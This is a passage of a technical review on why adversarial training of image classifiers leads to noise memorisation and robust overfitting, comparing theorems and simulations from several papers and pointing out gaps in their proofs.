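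The 2025 and 2026 analyses remove the part of the noise that points along the signal. This makes the data only slightly less realistic when σ is much smaller than α. In the running example, that part would typically have size 0.1, compared with 10 for the signal, so after cubing it would contribute a millionth as much as the signal.

The assumption that labels are correct matters more. On a mislabelled image, the learned signal contradicts the given label, so the margin falls as the signal grows and the loss derivative rises towards 1. The image's noise response then grows about twice as fast as at the start of training, and keeps growing until it outweighs the signal. In the running example, it would become large after roughly 33,000 steps, even though N·SNR³ is 100.

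Lee and Chung assume correct labels but include a few unlearnable samples, whose signal the network cannot represent. Learning the signal does not widen the margins of these samples, so their loss derivatives stay high until the network memorises their noise, much as with incorrect labels. They allow at most a small multiple of log d such samples. The noise memorised from each one also affects the responses to ordinary images, so the bound for ordinary images contains a term proportional to the number of unlearnable samples divided by √d. If there were many, they could disturb images that the network would otherwise classify through the signal.

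The patch model also assumes that every learnable image has the same signal vector. If there were ten perpendicular signal vectors instead, each in a tenth of the images, only N/10 images would contribute to learning each one. The ratio in the running example would then be 10 for each vector, and it would be lower for a vector that appeared in fewer images.

Finally, Lee and Chung assume that the signal vector points along a single coordinate axis, so an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can shorten the signal patch by at most ε. If the signal were spread evenly over all d coordinates, the same budget could shorten it by ε√d, which is a hundred times as much at d = 10,000. Some signal would then survive only if α exceeded ε√d. Their theorem requires ε to exceed σ, so α would also have to exceed σ√d, which means an SNR above 1. Their result for signals weaker than the noise therefore depends on the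 signal being concentrated in few coordinates.

### What the training attack may change

Li and Li (2025) restrict the training attack to the signal patch for simplicity. Lee and Chung adopt the same restriction and justify it by arguing that if training fails even against such a limited adversary, the failure must come from the samples that the network cannot learn.

The argument is unconvincing because the restriction probably makes memorisation easier, not harder. The noise-only filter built by hand earlier is unaffected by changes to the signal patch, but an adversary that could change the noise patches would defeat it. The absolute values of the filter's weights add up to about 80, so a budget of 0.0125, an eighth of σ, is enough to reduce its response from 1 to 0.

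Lee and Chung's theorem uses a budget that in general exceeds the largest coordinate of a noise patch, which is about 4σ in 10,000 dimensions. An adversary allowed to change every patch during training could therefore set every noise patch to zero. For a sample whose signal the network cannot represent, the output would then be zero, and memorising noise could not bring the worst-case loss below log 2, or 0.69. The budget in the 2025 analysis is also large enough to erase a noise patch. Both papers nevertheless measure robust test error against an adversary that may change every patch, a kind of attack not used in training.

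With a smaller budget, an attack on the noise patches would have two opposing effects. It lowers the margin, which keeps the loss derivative high and so feeds memorisation. It also changes the patch that enters the filter, which slows memorisation down. Consider a filter that consists mainly of one memorised noise patch. The ℓ∞ attack multiplies its response to that patch by

κ = 1 − 0.8ε/σ.

The attacked patch also overlaps with the original patch only κ times as much, so the growth rate of the noise response is multiplied by κ³, just as an attack on the signal replaces α³ with (α − ε)³. At ε = σ/2, κ is 0.6 and memorisation takes almost five times as long, but the noise response must become 1.7 times as large to reach the same margin. Above ε = 1.25σ, κ is negative, and the update removes the memorised patch from the filter. By this estimate, a small attack budget delays memorisation but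 eventually makes it stronger, while a large one prevents it. The estimate covers a single filter late in training, a case that neither the 2025 nor the 2026 theorem addresses.

The 2024 analysis lets the attack reach every patch. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is intractable because the network is non-linear, so Li and Li use a single gradient step of size η̃, capped at ε. The size of the resulting perturbation depends on the filters. In the first phase of training the responses are small, so the gradient is small and adversarial training behaves almost like ordinary training, and the network begins to learn the non-robust feature. The second phase starts once the cubed weights along that feature add up to about 1/η̃. The step is then large enough to erase the feature from the training images, and the network stops learning it. The attack always leaves at least a fraction 1 − ε/α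 of the robust feature's strength, and the network continues to learn that feature. In the simulation this fraction was 40%, and the shift from the first phase to the second came after about 150 epochs.

A memorised noise patch should be open to the same kind of attack. The paper's theorem is weak evidence for this because it gives the same bound on the noise response, about 1/√d, for adversarial training and for ordinary training, where no attack suppresses anything. The large sample size is enough to explain both results. The proof for adversarial training only refers back to the ordinary case, although an attack on all patches adds multiples of the random initial weights to the filters, which ordinary training does not. In its simulation, the paper tracks the two features but does not report the noise response.

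### Other activations and other training rules

The cubic activation shapes the result more than its technical role suggests. With plain ReLU the slope is constant, so the updates no longer depend on how large a response already is. In every step the signal response grows by about ηα²ḡ, where ḡ is the average loss derivative, and the noise response by about ησ²dgᵢ/N. While the loss derivatives are similar, their ratio stays close to

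N · SNR².

The noise response therefore grows with the signal response. In the running example, it reaches about 1% of the signal response and stays at that share. Whether this does harm depends on what fraction of the memorised noise leaks into the response to a new image. That fraction is about √(N/d), and the signal exceeds this leaked noise by a factor of about SNR²√(Nd).

Kou and colleagues proved in 2023 that the boundary between harmless and harmful memorisation in ordinary ReLU training lies where the square of this factor, N·d·SNR⁴, is of constant order. Their result does not cover adversarial training. A cubic model can predict harmful memorisation where a ReLU network would classify unperturbed images well. In the earlier example with an SNR of 0.1, a cubic network memorises the noise before it learns the signal. In a ReLU network with the same data, signal and noise contribute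 about equally to the training margins, but on a new image the signal is ten times as large as the leakage.

A change in the training rule can relax the condition on the SNR. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (2025) studies ordinary training in which the algorithm flips each label with a small probability and draws new flips at every step. The paper proves that this limits noise memorisation while the network learns the signal, so the network classifies new images well. Standard gradient descent on the same data memorises the noise, and its test error stays above a constant.

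A rough calculation for the cubic network shows how the flips limit memorisation. Let z be the margin of an image and g = 1/(1 + eᶻ) its loss derivative. With the correct label, the step pushes the noise response up in proportion to g. With a flipped label, it pushes the response down in proportion to 1 − g. The average push is

(1 − p)g − p(1 − g) = g − p.

The average push on the noise response is zero when the margin z equals log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 for p = 0.1. Above this margin, the noise response falls on average. A random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale, and standard inequalities limit the chance that it climbs far above its starting point. Without flips, the average push is always positive, so nothing comparable limits the noise response.

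The label flips affect the shared signal much less than the noise responses, because they partly cancel over the N images in each step. Each noise response receives the full effect of its own image's flips, so it fluctuates. It moves furthest when it is large, which keeps the average push on the signal slightly positive. As the signal grows, it raises the margins above the balance point, and the noise responses decline. This benefit depends on drawing new flips at every step, because a label that stays wrong throughout training makes the network memorise that image's noise.

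## How does a perturbation that nearly removes the signal lead to memorised noise?

If an attack removes almost all of the signal from every training image, the network can still use the signal to classify the unperturbed images, but the perturbed images contain little besides noise. Li and Li proved in 2025 that a network trained on both kinds of image learns the signal for the first kind and memorises the noise for the second. It then classifies new images correctly almost always, but is wrong about half the time when an adversary perturbs them. *Why Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting Both Happen in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) gave an earlier version of the proof with narrower assumptions.

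### The theorem

The training loss mixes unperturbed and perturbed images:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ (1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ f(Xᵢ)) + λ ℓ(yᵢ f(Xᵢ + δᵢ)) ].

The weight λ on the perturbed images may be close to 1 but not equal to it. The budget for attacking the signal patch is

ε = α · (1 − 1/(√d · polylog d)),

where polylog d stands for some power of log d. A perturbed image therefore keeps a leftover signal of strength α − ε, which is α/√d or slightly less. At d = 10,000 this is at most 1% of the original strength. Because the network cubes its responses, the signal's contribution to the output falls to a millionth of what it was.

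The theorem describes the network after a number of steps polynomial in d. With high probability, the signal then contributes a constant amount to the margin of an unperturbed image, so Σ_r ⟨w_r, u⟩³ is of order 1/α³. The noise patches of each training image also contribute a constant amount to that image's margin. As d grows, the clean test error and the robust training error both go to zero, while a lower bound on the robust test error approaches 1/2.

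Li and Li describe the signal as "partially" learned. The network's response to it is large enough to fit unperturbed images, but would have to be about √d times larger to fit the perturbed images as well.

### Three phases of training

In the running example, α = 10, σ = 0.1 and σ₀ = 0.001. Suppose half the loss weight is on perturbed images and the perturbation budget is 9.9, which leaves a signal of 0.1.

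In the first phase, the network learns the signal from the unperturbed images. The gradient from the perturbed images points in the same direction but is a million times weaker. The proof leaves it out and shows that the leading filter's signal component s grows at each step by at least a multiple of ηα³s² times the loss derivative of an unperturbed image. In the example, the signal response αs reaches 1 after about 1,300 steps, twice as many as in ordinary training, because only half of the loss weight contributes.

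The first phase depends on λ being less than 1. Standard adversarial training uses only perturbed images, which corresponds to λ = 1. In the example, the network would then need hundreds of millions of steps to learn the signal, but its response to the noise would become large after about 66,000 steps. It would memorise the noise without having learned the signal, and would do badly on new images even without an attack. The low clean test error in the theorem therefore comes from the unperturbed part of the loss.

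In the second phase, the signal almost stops growing. The unperturbed images have wide margins by now, so their loss derivatives are small. The perturbed images have margins close to zero, so their loss derivatives remain near 1/2, but there is hardly any signal in them to learn from. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof bounds the signal component by

s ≤ 1/α + (η(α − ε)³/N) Σ_t Σᵢ g̃ᵢ,

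where g̃ᵢ is the loss derivative of perturbed image i and the outer sum runs over the training steps since the first phase.

In the third phase, the noise response grows. The attack doesn't change the noise patches, so each perturbed image increases the response to its own noise at full strength, and g̃ᵢ doesn't fall until that response is large. In the example, this takes about 130,000 steps. In ordinary training on the same data, the noise response had grown by only 1% after a million steps.

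Once the network has memorised the noise, the perturbed training images get wide margins too, and the training loss falls roughly as 1/(ηt), where t is the number of steps since memorisation. The table shows the margins in the example when the noise responses have just reached 1.

| Image | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, unperturbed | 14 | 1 | right |
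| Training, perturbed | 0.000014 | 1 | right |
| New, unperturbed | 14 | at most about 0.001, random sign | right |
| New, perturbed | 0.000014 | at most about 0.001, random sign | close to a coin toss |

The 1/2 in the theorem comes from the last row. The network responds only weakly to a new image's noise, but the attack makes its response to the signal even weaker, so the noise usually determines the sign of the output.

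### How small the leftover signal has to be

After the first phase, the leftover signal and the noise compete to fit the perturbed images. The leftover signal has a head start, because the unperturbed images have already raised the signal component from about σ₀ to about 1/α. The growth formula from ordinary training gives a time of about α/(η(α − ε)³) for the leftover signal and N/(ησ₀σ³d^(3/2)) for the noise. The noise wins if

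N · ((α − ε)/(σ√d))³ < ασ₀.

The left side is the ratio N·SNR³, calculated for perturbed images. Without the head start, the network would fit these images by memorising noise whenever the ratio was below 1. With the head start, the ratio has to be below ασ₀, which is 0.01 in the example. The actual ratio is 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, so the network memorises the noise. It would need more than five million steps to fit the perturbed images using the leftover signal.

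A slightly weaker attack, with a budget of 9, removes 90% of the signal. After about 6,000 steps, the network fits the perturbed images using the remaining signal, and its noise response stays small. By this estimate, the network in the example memorises noise only if the attack removes more than about 96% of the signal.

The budget assumption therefore causes the memorisation in this theorem. Lee and Chung use budgets that leave more of the signal intact, and in their analysis memorisation occurs only when the network cannot represent the signal in some images.

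A network can also memorise noise in this way without an adversary, if some images naturally have a weak signal. *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* analyses a data set in which most images have a signal of strength about d^0.249 and a small fraction have one of strength d^−0.251. Plain gradient descent learns the signal from the strong images, whose loss derivatives then vanish, and fits the weak images by memorising their noise. The noise scale is the same as in the 2023 version of Li and Li's theorem, and the two signal strengths match, up to logarithms, those of its unperturbed and perturbed signals, so the adversary there in effect makes a weak copy of every image.

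The momentum paper also describes a remedy, gradient descent with momentum, which updates the weights using an average of past gradients. The older gradients still point along the signal, so the weights keep growing in that direction after the network has fitted the strong images. The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 by shuffling the colour channels of 10% of the images to make them harder. Plain gradient descent reached a test accuracy of 68%, but only 35% on the altered images. Momentum raised these to 79% and 53%. Li and Li's theorem covers only plain gradient descent, so it does not show whether momentum would also reduce memorisation when every image has a weak copy.

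### Gaps in the proof

The 2025 theorem allows α to be d raised to any exponent between 0 and 1, and σ to be d raised to any exponent between −1 and 0, provided that the SNR grows with d. This range is too wide. For example, if α = d^0.9 and σ = d^−0.5, the attack leaves a signal of length about d^0.4, while a noise patch has length 1. At d = 10,000, the remaining signal is about 40 times as long as the noise, before logarithmic factors. The network would fit the perturbed images through the signal, so the theorem's conclusion would be false.

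The proof has to show that the leftover signal never catches up. It does so by adding up the loss derivatives of the perturbed images, averaged over the training set, and bounding the total over all of training by about 1/(ησ₀). Since σ₀ is about 1/√d, the bound on the signal component becomes

s ≤ 1/α + α³/d.

The second term is no larger than the first only if α ≤ d^(1/4). Another step, which bounds the noise responses, requires σ²d to be at most about 1. This second condition looks avoidable, because a growing noise response reduces its own loss derivative. Neither condition appears among the 2025 assumptions, but the 2023 version satisfied both, with α ≈ d^0.249 and σ = d^−0.509. Li and Li apparently widened the ranges of α and σ without adapting the proof.

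The bound of 1/(ησ₀) also seems to lack a factor of N. Until the network memorises the noise, every perturbed image has a loss derivative of about 1/2, so the total over those steps is about half the number of steps. When noise patches have length 1, this is of order N/(ησ₀). The factor may have been lost in adapting the momentum paper's argument. In that paper, only about log log d images have a weak signal, so averaging over all N images makes their total contribution small. Averaging doesn't have this effect in adversarial training, because every image has a perturbed copy with a weak signal.

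The result may survive the missing factor, because the bound on s is looser than necessary and comparing the two times directly suggests that, with the 2023 values, the noise is still learned before the signal for up to roughly √d images. The proof's limit on N, about σd/SNR⁴, is a more serious problem because it is less than one image for the 2023 values. The proof as written therefore does not establish the theorem even for the narrower values, although the growth estimates support the theorem's conclusion when α is not too large and there are few images.

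### Whether a robust classifier was available

A high robust test error is informative about training only if a better classifier exists. One exists when the adversary changes only the signal patch. A single noise-free filter that points along u classifies every perturbed image correctly, because the remaining signal is small but still has the right sign. Training on the mixed loss does not find this classifier, or at least not before the network has memorised the noise.

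The formal definition of robust test error allows changes to every patch, which makes the budget far more powerful. Suppose a positive image has its signal in the first patch, a negative image has its signal in the second, and both have the same noise vector in the other patch. If the noise is much weaker than the signal, the two images are about 1.4α apart, so their midpoint is about 0.7α from each, well within a budget of almost α. Whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of the two images. If the signal's position varies, every positive image can be paired with a negative one in this way, so every classifier has a robust test error of at least 1/2.

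Li and Li state that the two classes remain separated because ε is less than α. This is correct only for images whose signals are in the same patch. The lower bound of 1/2 against the full adversary is therefore not evidence of overfitting. The proof avoids this problem because its bound comes from an attack on the signal patch alone.

The 2025 paper's simulation has a simpler version of the same difficulty. The signal strength and the budget were both 10, and σ was 1. The network had ten filters and trained for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

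| Accuracy | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 100% | 98.5% |
| Perturbed | 100% | 17.5% |

With a budget equal to α, the adversary can erase the signal patch completely. Nothing in the image then depends on the label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. This explains the drop in accuracy from 98.5% to 50%, but not the further drop to 17.5%. The attack must also have exploited something else, possibly the memorised noise or the random initial weights, but the reported accuracies do not distinguish between the two.

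As predicted, the signal's contribution in the run rose first and levelled off, and then the noise contributions of all 20 training images rose. This happened with an SNR of only 1, although the theorem assumes that the SNR grows with d. But the simulation cannot show that training missed a robust classifier, since none existed. A budget of 9, with the attack restricted to the signal patch, would have been a better test, because a filter along u would then be fully robust. The growth formulas suggest that the network would still memorise the noise, which would take about 15 steps, whereas the leftover signal would need about 50 to fit the perturbed images. These numbers are rough because the learning rate is so large.

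### How many parameters memorisation needs

Li and Li also compare memorisation with true robustness in a more general setting, without patches or a training algorithm. They assume that a network of moderate size can classify unperturbed data perfectly but is not robust, and that images of different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. They then construct a classifier that behaves like this network almost everywhere, but outputs a training image's stored label for any input within the perturbation budget of that image. This classifier has no clean test error and no robust training error, but its robust test error remains above a positive constant.

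Storing the balls takes fairly few parameters. For each training image, a ReLU network has to compute the squared distance from the input to that image and check whether the input is within the perturbation budget. This takes about D parameters, where D is the number of values in the whole input, so N images take about ND parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, ND is about 150 million.

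Robustness on new images can require many more parameters. Li and Li prove that for some data distributions, any ReLU network needs a number of parameters exponential in D to bring its robust test error below a certain constant. The proof places exponentially many points close to a flat part of the decision boundary and assigns each to one side or the other arbitrarily. A family of networks that can handle every such assignment must be able to produce an enormous number of labellings. The number of parameters limits how many labellings ReLU networks can produce, so these networks need exponentially many parameters.

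The exponential bound covers the worst case, in which the data's boundary has no pattern to exploit. It does not explain the failure in the patch model, because a single filter along u withstands attacks on the signal patch. The network is large enough to be robust, but gradient descent leads it to memorise the noise instead.

Memorisation in the patch model also needs far fewer than ND weights. The 2025 theorem uses a number of filters proportional to N, which gives about Nd weights, but in the 2023 version the number of filters is only a power of log d. The hand-built filter described earlier fits the noise of 100 images with 10,000 weights, whereas ND is two million for two-patch images of that size. So few weights are enough because the filter only has to withstand changes to the signal patch, while the stored balls protect each training image against changes in every direction.

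## Why can memorised noise spare clean accuracy and break robust accuracy?

Memorised noise can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged because the noise in a new image points in a random direction and barely overlaps with the noise the network has memorised. An adversary, however, can choose the direction of its perturbation. If it adds a faint copy of a memorised patch to a new image, the network's response can be more than a hundred times as large as its response to the image's own noise, which can ruin robust accuracy.

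### How a filter responds to patches it has not memorised

Suppose that a filter's response to one training patch ξ has grown to ρ. The filter then contains the vector

w = ρ ξ / ‖ξ‖².

For d = 10,000, σ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the squared length of ξ is 100, so a typical weight is about 0.001 in size. The response of w to other inputs depends on its Euclidean length and the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The length is ρ/(σ√d), here 0.1. The sum is 0.8ρ/σ, here 8, with the factor 0.8 appearing because a Gaussian value lies on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean.

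With a fresh noise patch, the response is a sum of 10,000 products with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave about σ times the length of w. An ℓ∞ adversary shifts every coordinate by ε and chooses the direction of each shift so that all the products have the same sign. The response to the perturbation is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 adversary with budget ε₂ does best by adding a multiple of ξ, which produces a response of ε₂ times the length of w.

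| Input | Response | Value for ρ = 1 | After cubing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memorised patch | ρ | 1 | 1 |
| A fresh noise patch | about ρ/√d | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| An ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.2 | 0.8ρε/σ | 1.6 | about 4 |
| An ℓ2 perturbation with ε₂ = 0.2 | ρε₂/(σ√d) | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| An ℓ2 perturbation with ε₂ = 20 | ρε₂/(σ√d) | 2 | 8 |

The ℓ∞ perturbation changes each coordinate by only twice the standard deviation of the noise, but the response to it before the activation is 160 times the response to a fresh patch. The cubic activation increases this factor to about 4 million.

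The budget of an ℓ∞ attack has to be compared with σ. At ε = 1.25σ, the perturbation produces the full memorised response ρ. At ε = 0.5σ, it produces only 0.4ρ, which contributes 0.06 to the output when ρ is 1. The budget of an ℓ2 attack has to be compared with the length of a whole noise patch, σ√d, which is 10 here. The ℓ∞ perturbation in the table has a Euclidean length of 20, so the same number allows a far larger change as an ℓ∞ budget than as an ℓ2 budget.

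The gap between clean and robust accuracy widens as the dimension d grows. At a fixed σ, the response to fresh noise falls as 1/√d, while the response to the ℓ∞ attack stays the same. If σ shrinks as 1/√d, as in Li and Li's 2024 analysis, the ℓ∞ response to a memorised patch grows as √d.

Memorising more images strengthens the responses to fresh noise and to adversarial perturbations by the same factor. If a filter has memorised N patches to the same degree, its length and the sum of its absolute weights are both √N times those of a filter that has memorised one. With 100 patches, as in the filter built by hand earlier, the response to fresh noise is only 0.1, but a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can produce a response of 16.

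### Removing the signal, or adding memorised noise

An attack on a new image can remove the signal that the network relies on, which is how Li and Li obtain their lower bound on the robust test error. It can also leave most of the signal in place and add enough memorised noise to outweigh it, which is how Lee and Chung obtain theirs.

Removing the signal takes a budget close to α. In the running example, with α = 10 and a budget of 9.9, the signal left in a new image produces a response of about 0.024. The memorised noise of 100 images adds a response of about 0.1 with a random sign, so the prediction is right about 60% of the time. Without the memorised noise, only the filter's random initial weights would respond to the new image's noise. That response would be about 0.01, and the prediction would be right about 99% of the time.

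To add memorised noise to an image, an attacker needs a budget that is large compared with σ, even if it is small compared with α. In Lee and Chung's theorem, the network learns the signal and also memorises the noise of at least one sample whose signal it cannot represent. Suppose that the learned signal contributes 14 to the margin of a new image and that the memorised response ρ is 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, or 3% of the signal strength, lowers the signal's contribution only to 12.8. On the noise patch, the same budget produces a response of 2.4 with the wrong sign. This contributes −13.8, so the margin becomes negative and the network misclassifies the image. If ρ were 2.4 instead of 1, a budget of about 0.125 would be enough.

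This calculation probably explains why Lee and Chung require ε to exceed σ by a factor that grows with the number of filters. Their bounds allow the signal to contribute up to 27m·log T, where m is the number of filters and T the number of steps. With ten filters and a million steps, that limit is about 3,700, and an attacker using a memorised response of 1 needs a budget of about 19σ to outweigh it. A typical network would fail at a much smaller budget.

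Removing the signal should leave accuracy close to chance. Adding memorised noise pushes the output to the wrong side of the decision boundary for both labels, so robust accuracy can fall close to zero. However, Lee and Chung prove only that the error is at least about one half.

Combining the two attacks could explain the robust test accuracy of 17.5% in Li and Li's simulation. The ℓ2 budget of 10 equalled the typical length of a noise patch. An adversary that perturbed each patch by about 7.1 would cut the signal's contribution to 2.5% of its original value and could add 71% of a memorised patch. If the full memorised patch had a response of 1, the added portion would contribute 0.35, which would cancel what remained of an original signal contribution of 14.

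### Why a small noise response does not prove robustness

A small noise response does not make a network safe, even if a large one makes it vulnerable. The noise responses measure a filter along only N directions, one for each training patch. With 100 training patches in 10,000 dimensions, a filter could have no response to the training noise but still have large weights in the other directions, all of which an adversary can use.

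Random initial weights are enough for an attack, as shown earlier. With σ₀ = 0.001, these weights are about as large as the weights of a memorised patch with ρ = 1. An untrained filter is therefore just as vulnerable, although its noise response is only a hundredth as large.

A proof of robustness therefore has to bound ε times the sum of the absolute weights outside the signal direction. Lee and Chung can bound this when the network can represent the signal in every sample. Outside the signal direction, their filters contain only initial weights and memorised noise. If the noise coefficients stay near the initial noise response σ₀σ√d, the memorised noise adds at most about √(N/d) times what the initial weights add to the sum, or 10% in the example. The initial weights then make up most of the sum, so the proof needs the cap on ε·m·σ₀·d.

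### When fitting noise is harmless

Benign overfitting means that a model fits every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. Several papers ask whether this can also happen under attack. They mostly use a simpler data model, in which signal and noise share a single vector,

x = y·αu + ξ,

where the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 per coordinate and a small share ν of the labels is wrong. A classifier can then at best reach an error of about ν.

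Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit benignly. Their training attack may change the whole input. For an ℓ2 budget ε, the robust test error after long training is at most

ν + exp( −c₁ [ (α² − 4εα) / ((c₂ + ε)√d) − ε ]² ),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The bound on the clean error is the same without the final −ε. The dimension must exceed constant multiples of Nα² and N²·log N, and the budget must stay below both a constant and the margin that separates the two classes in the training data. If α grows faster than d^(1/4), both errors approach ν in high dimension.

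For ℓp norms with p above 2, the final ε in the bound is multiplied by d^(1/2 − 1/p), which approaches √d as the norm approaches ℓ∞. This is consistent with the factor of 80 between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 responses in the table above, where both budgets were 0.2. In simulations with 50 training vectors and 10% wrong labels, Chen and colleagues used budgets of 0.1 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. As the dimension grew, the robust error fell towards 10% when α was d^0.3 or d^0.4, but fell and then rose when α was d^0.2.

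Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended the result to two-layer networks, including ones with ReLU activation. They start from very small weights arranged so that the initial output is zero, and leave the data unperturbed in the first step. The ℓ2 budget during training may be as large as α. The network then fits all the training data robustly, including the wrong labels, and its clean error is at most ν + 2exp(−cNα⁴/d) for some constant c. For the robust error, the bound is

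ν + 2exp( −c [ α²√(N/d)/C − ε ]² ), provided that ε ≤ α²√(N/d)/C,

where C is a large constant. The budget for which the network is provably robust can therefore be much smaller than the one allowed in training.

Wang and colleagues question the earlier result for linear classifiers because Chen and colleagues do not show that the robust training error is small. The objection seems answerable, because Chen and colleagues use a lemma by which the classifier's direction converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin on the training set. Their budget is below the separating margin, so this worst-case margin is positive and the robust training error eventually reaches zero.

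### Why the budget decides whether overfitting is benign

A linear classifier θ that simply adds up all the training vectors, each multiplied by its label, explains the form of these bounds. When the labels are correct, it is

θ = Nαu + Σᵢ yᵢξᵢ.

The signal response to a new input is Nα². The memorised noise has length √(Nd), so the response to fresh noise has a standard deviation of about √(Nd). The signal response is therefore about α²√(N/d) standard deviations above zero, and this number determines the clean error. An ℓ2 attack subtracts ε times the length of θ, which is ε standard deviations. The bound of Wang and colleagues contains the difference between these two numbers, up to constants.

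When d = 10,000, N = 100 and α = 6, θ has a length of about 1,170, including the signal's contribution. The signal response of 3,600 is then about 3.1 standard deviations above zero. The margin on a training input is about 13,600, and memorised noise makes up almost three quarters of it.

| ℓ2 budget | Training error under attack | Test error under attack | Test error under attack for a classifier along u |
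|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 0% | 47% | 0.1% |

At a budget of 1, the overfitting is nearly benign. At a budget of 3, the same weights give perfect robust training accuracy and high clean test accuracy, but robust test accuracy is close to chance. A classifier along u is wrong only 0.1% of the time at that budget, so a robust classifier does exist. Against an ℓ∞ attack, θ would fail at a budget of about 0.04, which is 1/25 of the noise's standard deviation.

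Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget would not correct θ. On a linear classifier, such an attack lowers every training margin by the same amount, ε‖θ‖. The same direction then maximises both the ordinary and the worst-case margin, so ordinary and adversarial training converge to it as long as the data remain separable under attack. In this example that direction is close to θ. Robust generalisation can therefore fail even without a non-linear network.

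Wang and colleagues also prove that once ε reaches α, every classifier has a robust error of at least one half, as in the patch model. This lower bound roughly matches their upper bound when Nα²/d is of constant order. When that ratio is much smaller, the trained network can lose its robustness at values of ε that a better classifier would withstand.

### When fitting noise is harmful

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, reach the opposite conclusion for linear regression. They train without an adversary and take the shortest weight vector that fits every noisy label exactly. As the sample grows, its error on unperturbed inputs goes to zero, but its error under adversarial perturbations of any fixed ℓ2 size grows without limit. The true function is robust, so the vulnerability comes from the fitting.

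For a linear model, the squared error under attack is at least the ordinary error plus ε² times the squared length of the weights, and at most twice that sum. What matters is therefore how long the weights become when they fit the label noise. Their data have a few directions with large variance and a long tail of directions with small variance, in which the model can store noise. Let L be the total variance of the tail, R the effective number of directions in it, and τ² the variance of the label noise. Up to constants, fitting the noise in N labels adds

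Nτ²/R to the error on fresh inputs, and at least ε²·Nτ²/L to the error under attack.

The calculation is the same as for a memorised noise patch, with τ in place of ρ. For isotropic patches, R = d and L = σ²d.

The two terms can move in opposite directions. In one of the paper's examples, R is N^(3/2), L is about N^(3/4) and τ² is 1/log N. With a million samples, label noise causes an error of order 0.0001 on fresh data, while the squared length of the weights is about 2. The squared length does explode as N grows, but very slowly in this example, reaching about 36 with 10¹² samples.

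Without label noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true ones and cannot be longer, so they remain robust. A ridge penalty shortens the weights but helps only partly. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, either a ridge model's error under attack explodes or its clean error converges more slowly than the unpenalised model's, by a factor that grows without limit. The theorem allows a model whose clean error goes to zero slowly while its error under attack stays bounded, so the abstract's claim that the two errors cannot both be small is too strong. The results without a penalty also hold for very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training, because such networks behave almost like linear models.

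Fitting wrong labels can also harm robust accuracy whatever the type of model. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) considers data concentrated in a limited number of small balls, each containing only one class. If the sample is large enough, every ball contains a mislabelled training point with high probability. A classifier that fits all the training labels is wrong at that point, and an adversary with a budget of twice the ball's radius can move any other input in the ball onto it. The robust error is then at least the share of the data inside the balls. For 100 balls that each hold 1% of the data, with 10% of labels wrong, about 9,200 training points are enough for this to hold with 99% probability.

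A classifier that memorises label noise can still have zero clean error. Sanyal and colleagues describe one that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. A new input almost never coincides with one of these points, but an adversary can always move an input to the nearest one.

### How the results fit together

The results concern different attacks and different kinds of noise.

| Result | What the model memorises | Attack during training | Attack at test time | Error under attack |
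|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | noise patches of every image | signal patch only | removes almost all of the signal | at least about 1/2 |
| Lee and Chung | noise patches of a few unlearnable samples | signal patch only | ℓ∞, above σ and below α | at least about 1/2 |
| Chen and colleagues | noise vectors, including mislabelled ones | whole input | ℓp, below a constant | close to ν |
| Wang and colleagues | noise vectors, including mislabelled ones | whole input | ℓ2, below about α²√(N/d) | close to ν |
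| Hao and Zhang | noise in regression labels | none | any fixed ℓ2 budget | grows without limit |
| Sanyal and colleagues | wrong labels | any method that fits them | twice the radius of a ball | at least the share of data in the balls |

Most of the disagreement comes from the perturbation budget and the dimension d. Chen and colleagues keep the ℓ2 budget below a constant, while a noise vector is about √d long, so an adversary can add only a tiny fraction of a memorised noise vector. Lee and Chung use an ℓ∞ budget large enough for the adversary to add a full copy of a memorised patch.

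Hao and Zhang attribute the difference between their result and that of Chen and colleagues to the level of label noise. In Hao and Zhang's theorem, noise is harmful when its variance is much larger than L/N. In the model of Chen and colleagues, L is about d and d exceeds N², so the variance would have to be larger than N, which is impossible for labels of +1 and −1. Even a constant share of wrong labels therefore counts as low noise, but only relative to the dimension.

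The training method matters more in regression than in classification. A classifier can fit wrong labels under attack by scaling up all its weights, which widens every positive worst-case margin in proportion. In regression, larger weights always increase the error under attack, so adversarial training discourages an exact fit to noisy labels. In the patch model, the effect of adversarial training depends on which patches the training attack may change.

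On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks failed to fit some mislabelled images, along with unusual images that were correctly labelled. Their theorem requires a perfect fit, so it does not apply to these networks.

Memorised labels and memorised patches are also exploited by different attacks. To exploit a wrong label in an arbitrary classifier, the adversary has to move an input to the mislabelled training point. In the running example, two independent noise patches are about 14 apart in ℓ2 distance and about 0.55 apart in ℓ∞ distance. To exploit a filter that has memorised a patch, the adversary only has to add the patch's direction to the input, and a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 10 or an ℓ∞ norm of 0.125 produces the full memorised response.

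## Does noise memorisation explain robust overfitting in image classifiers?

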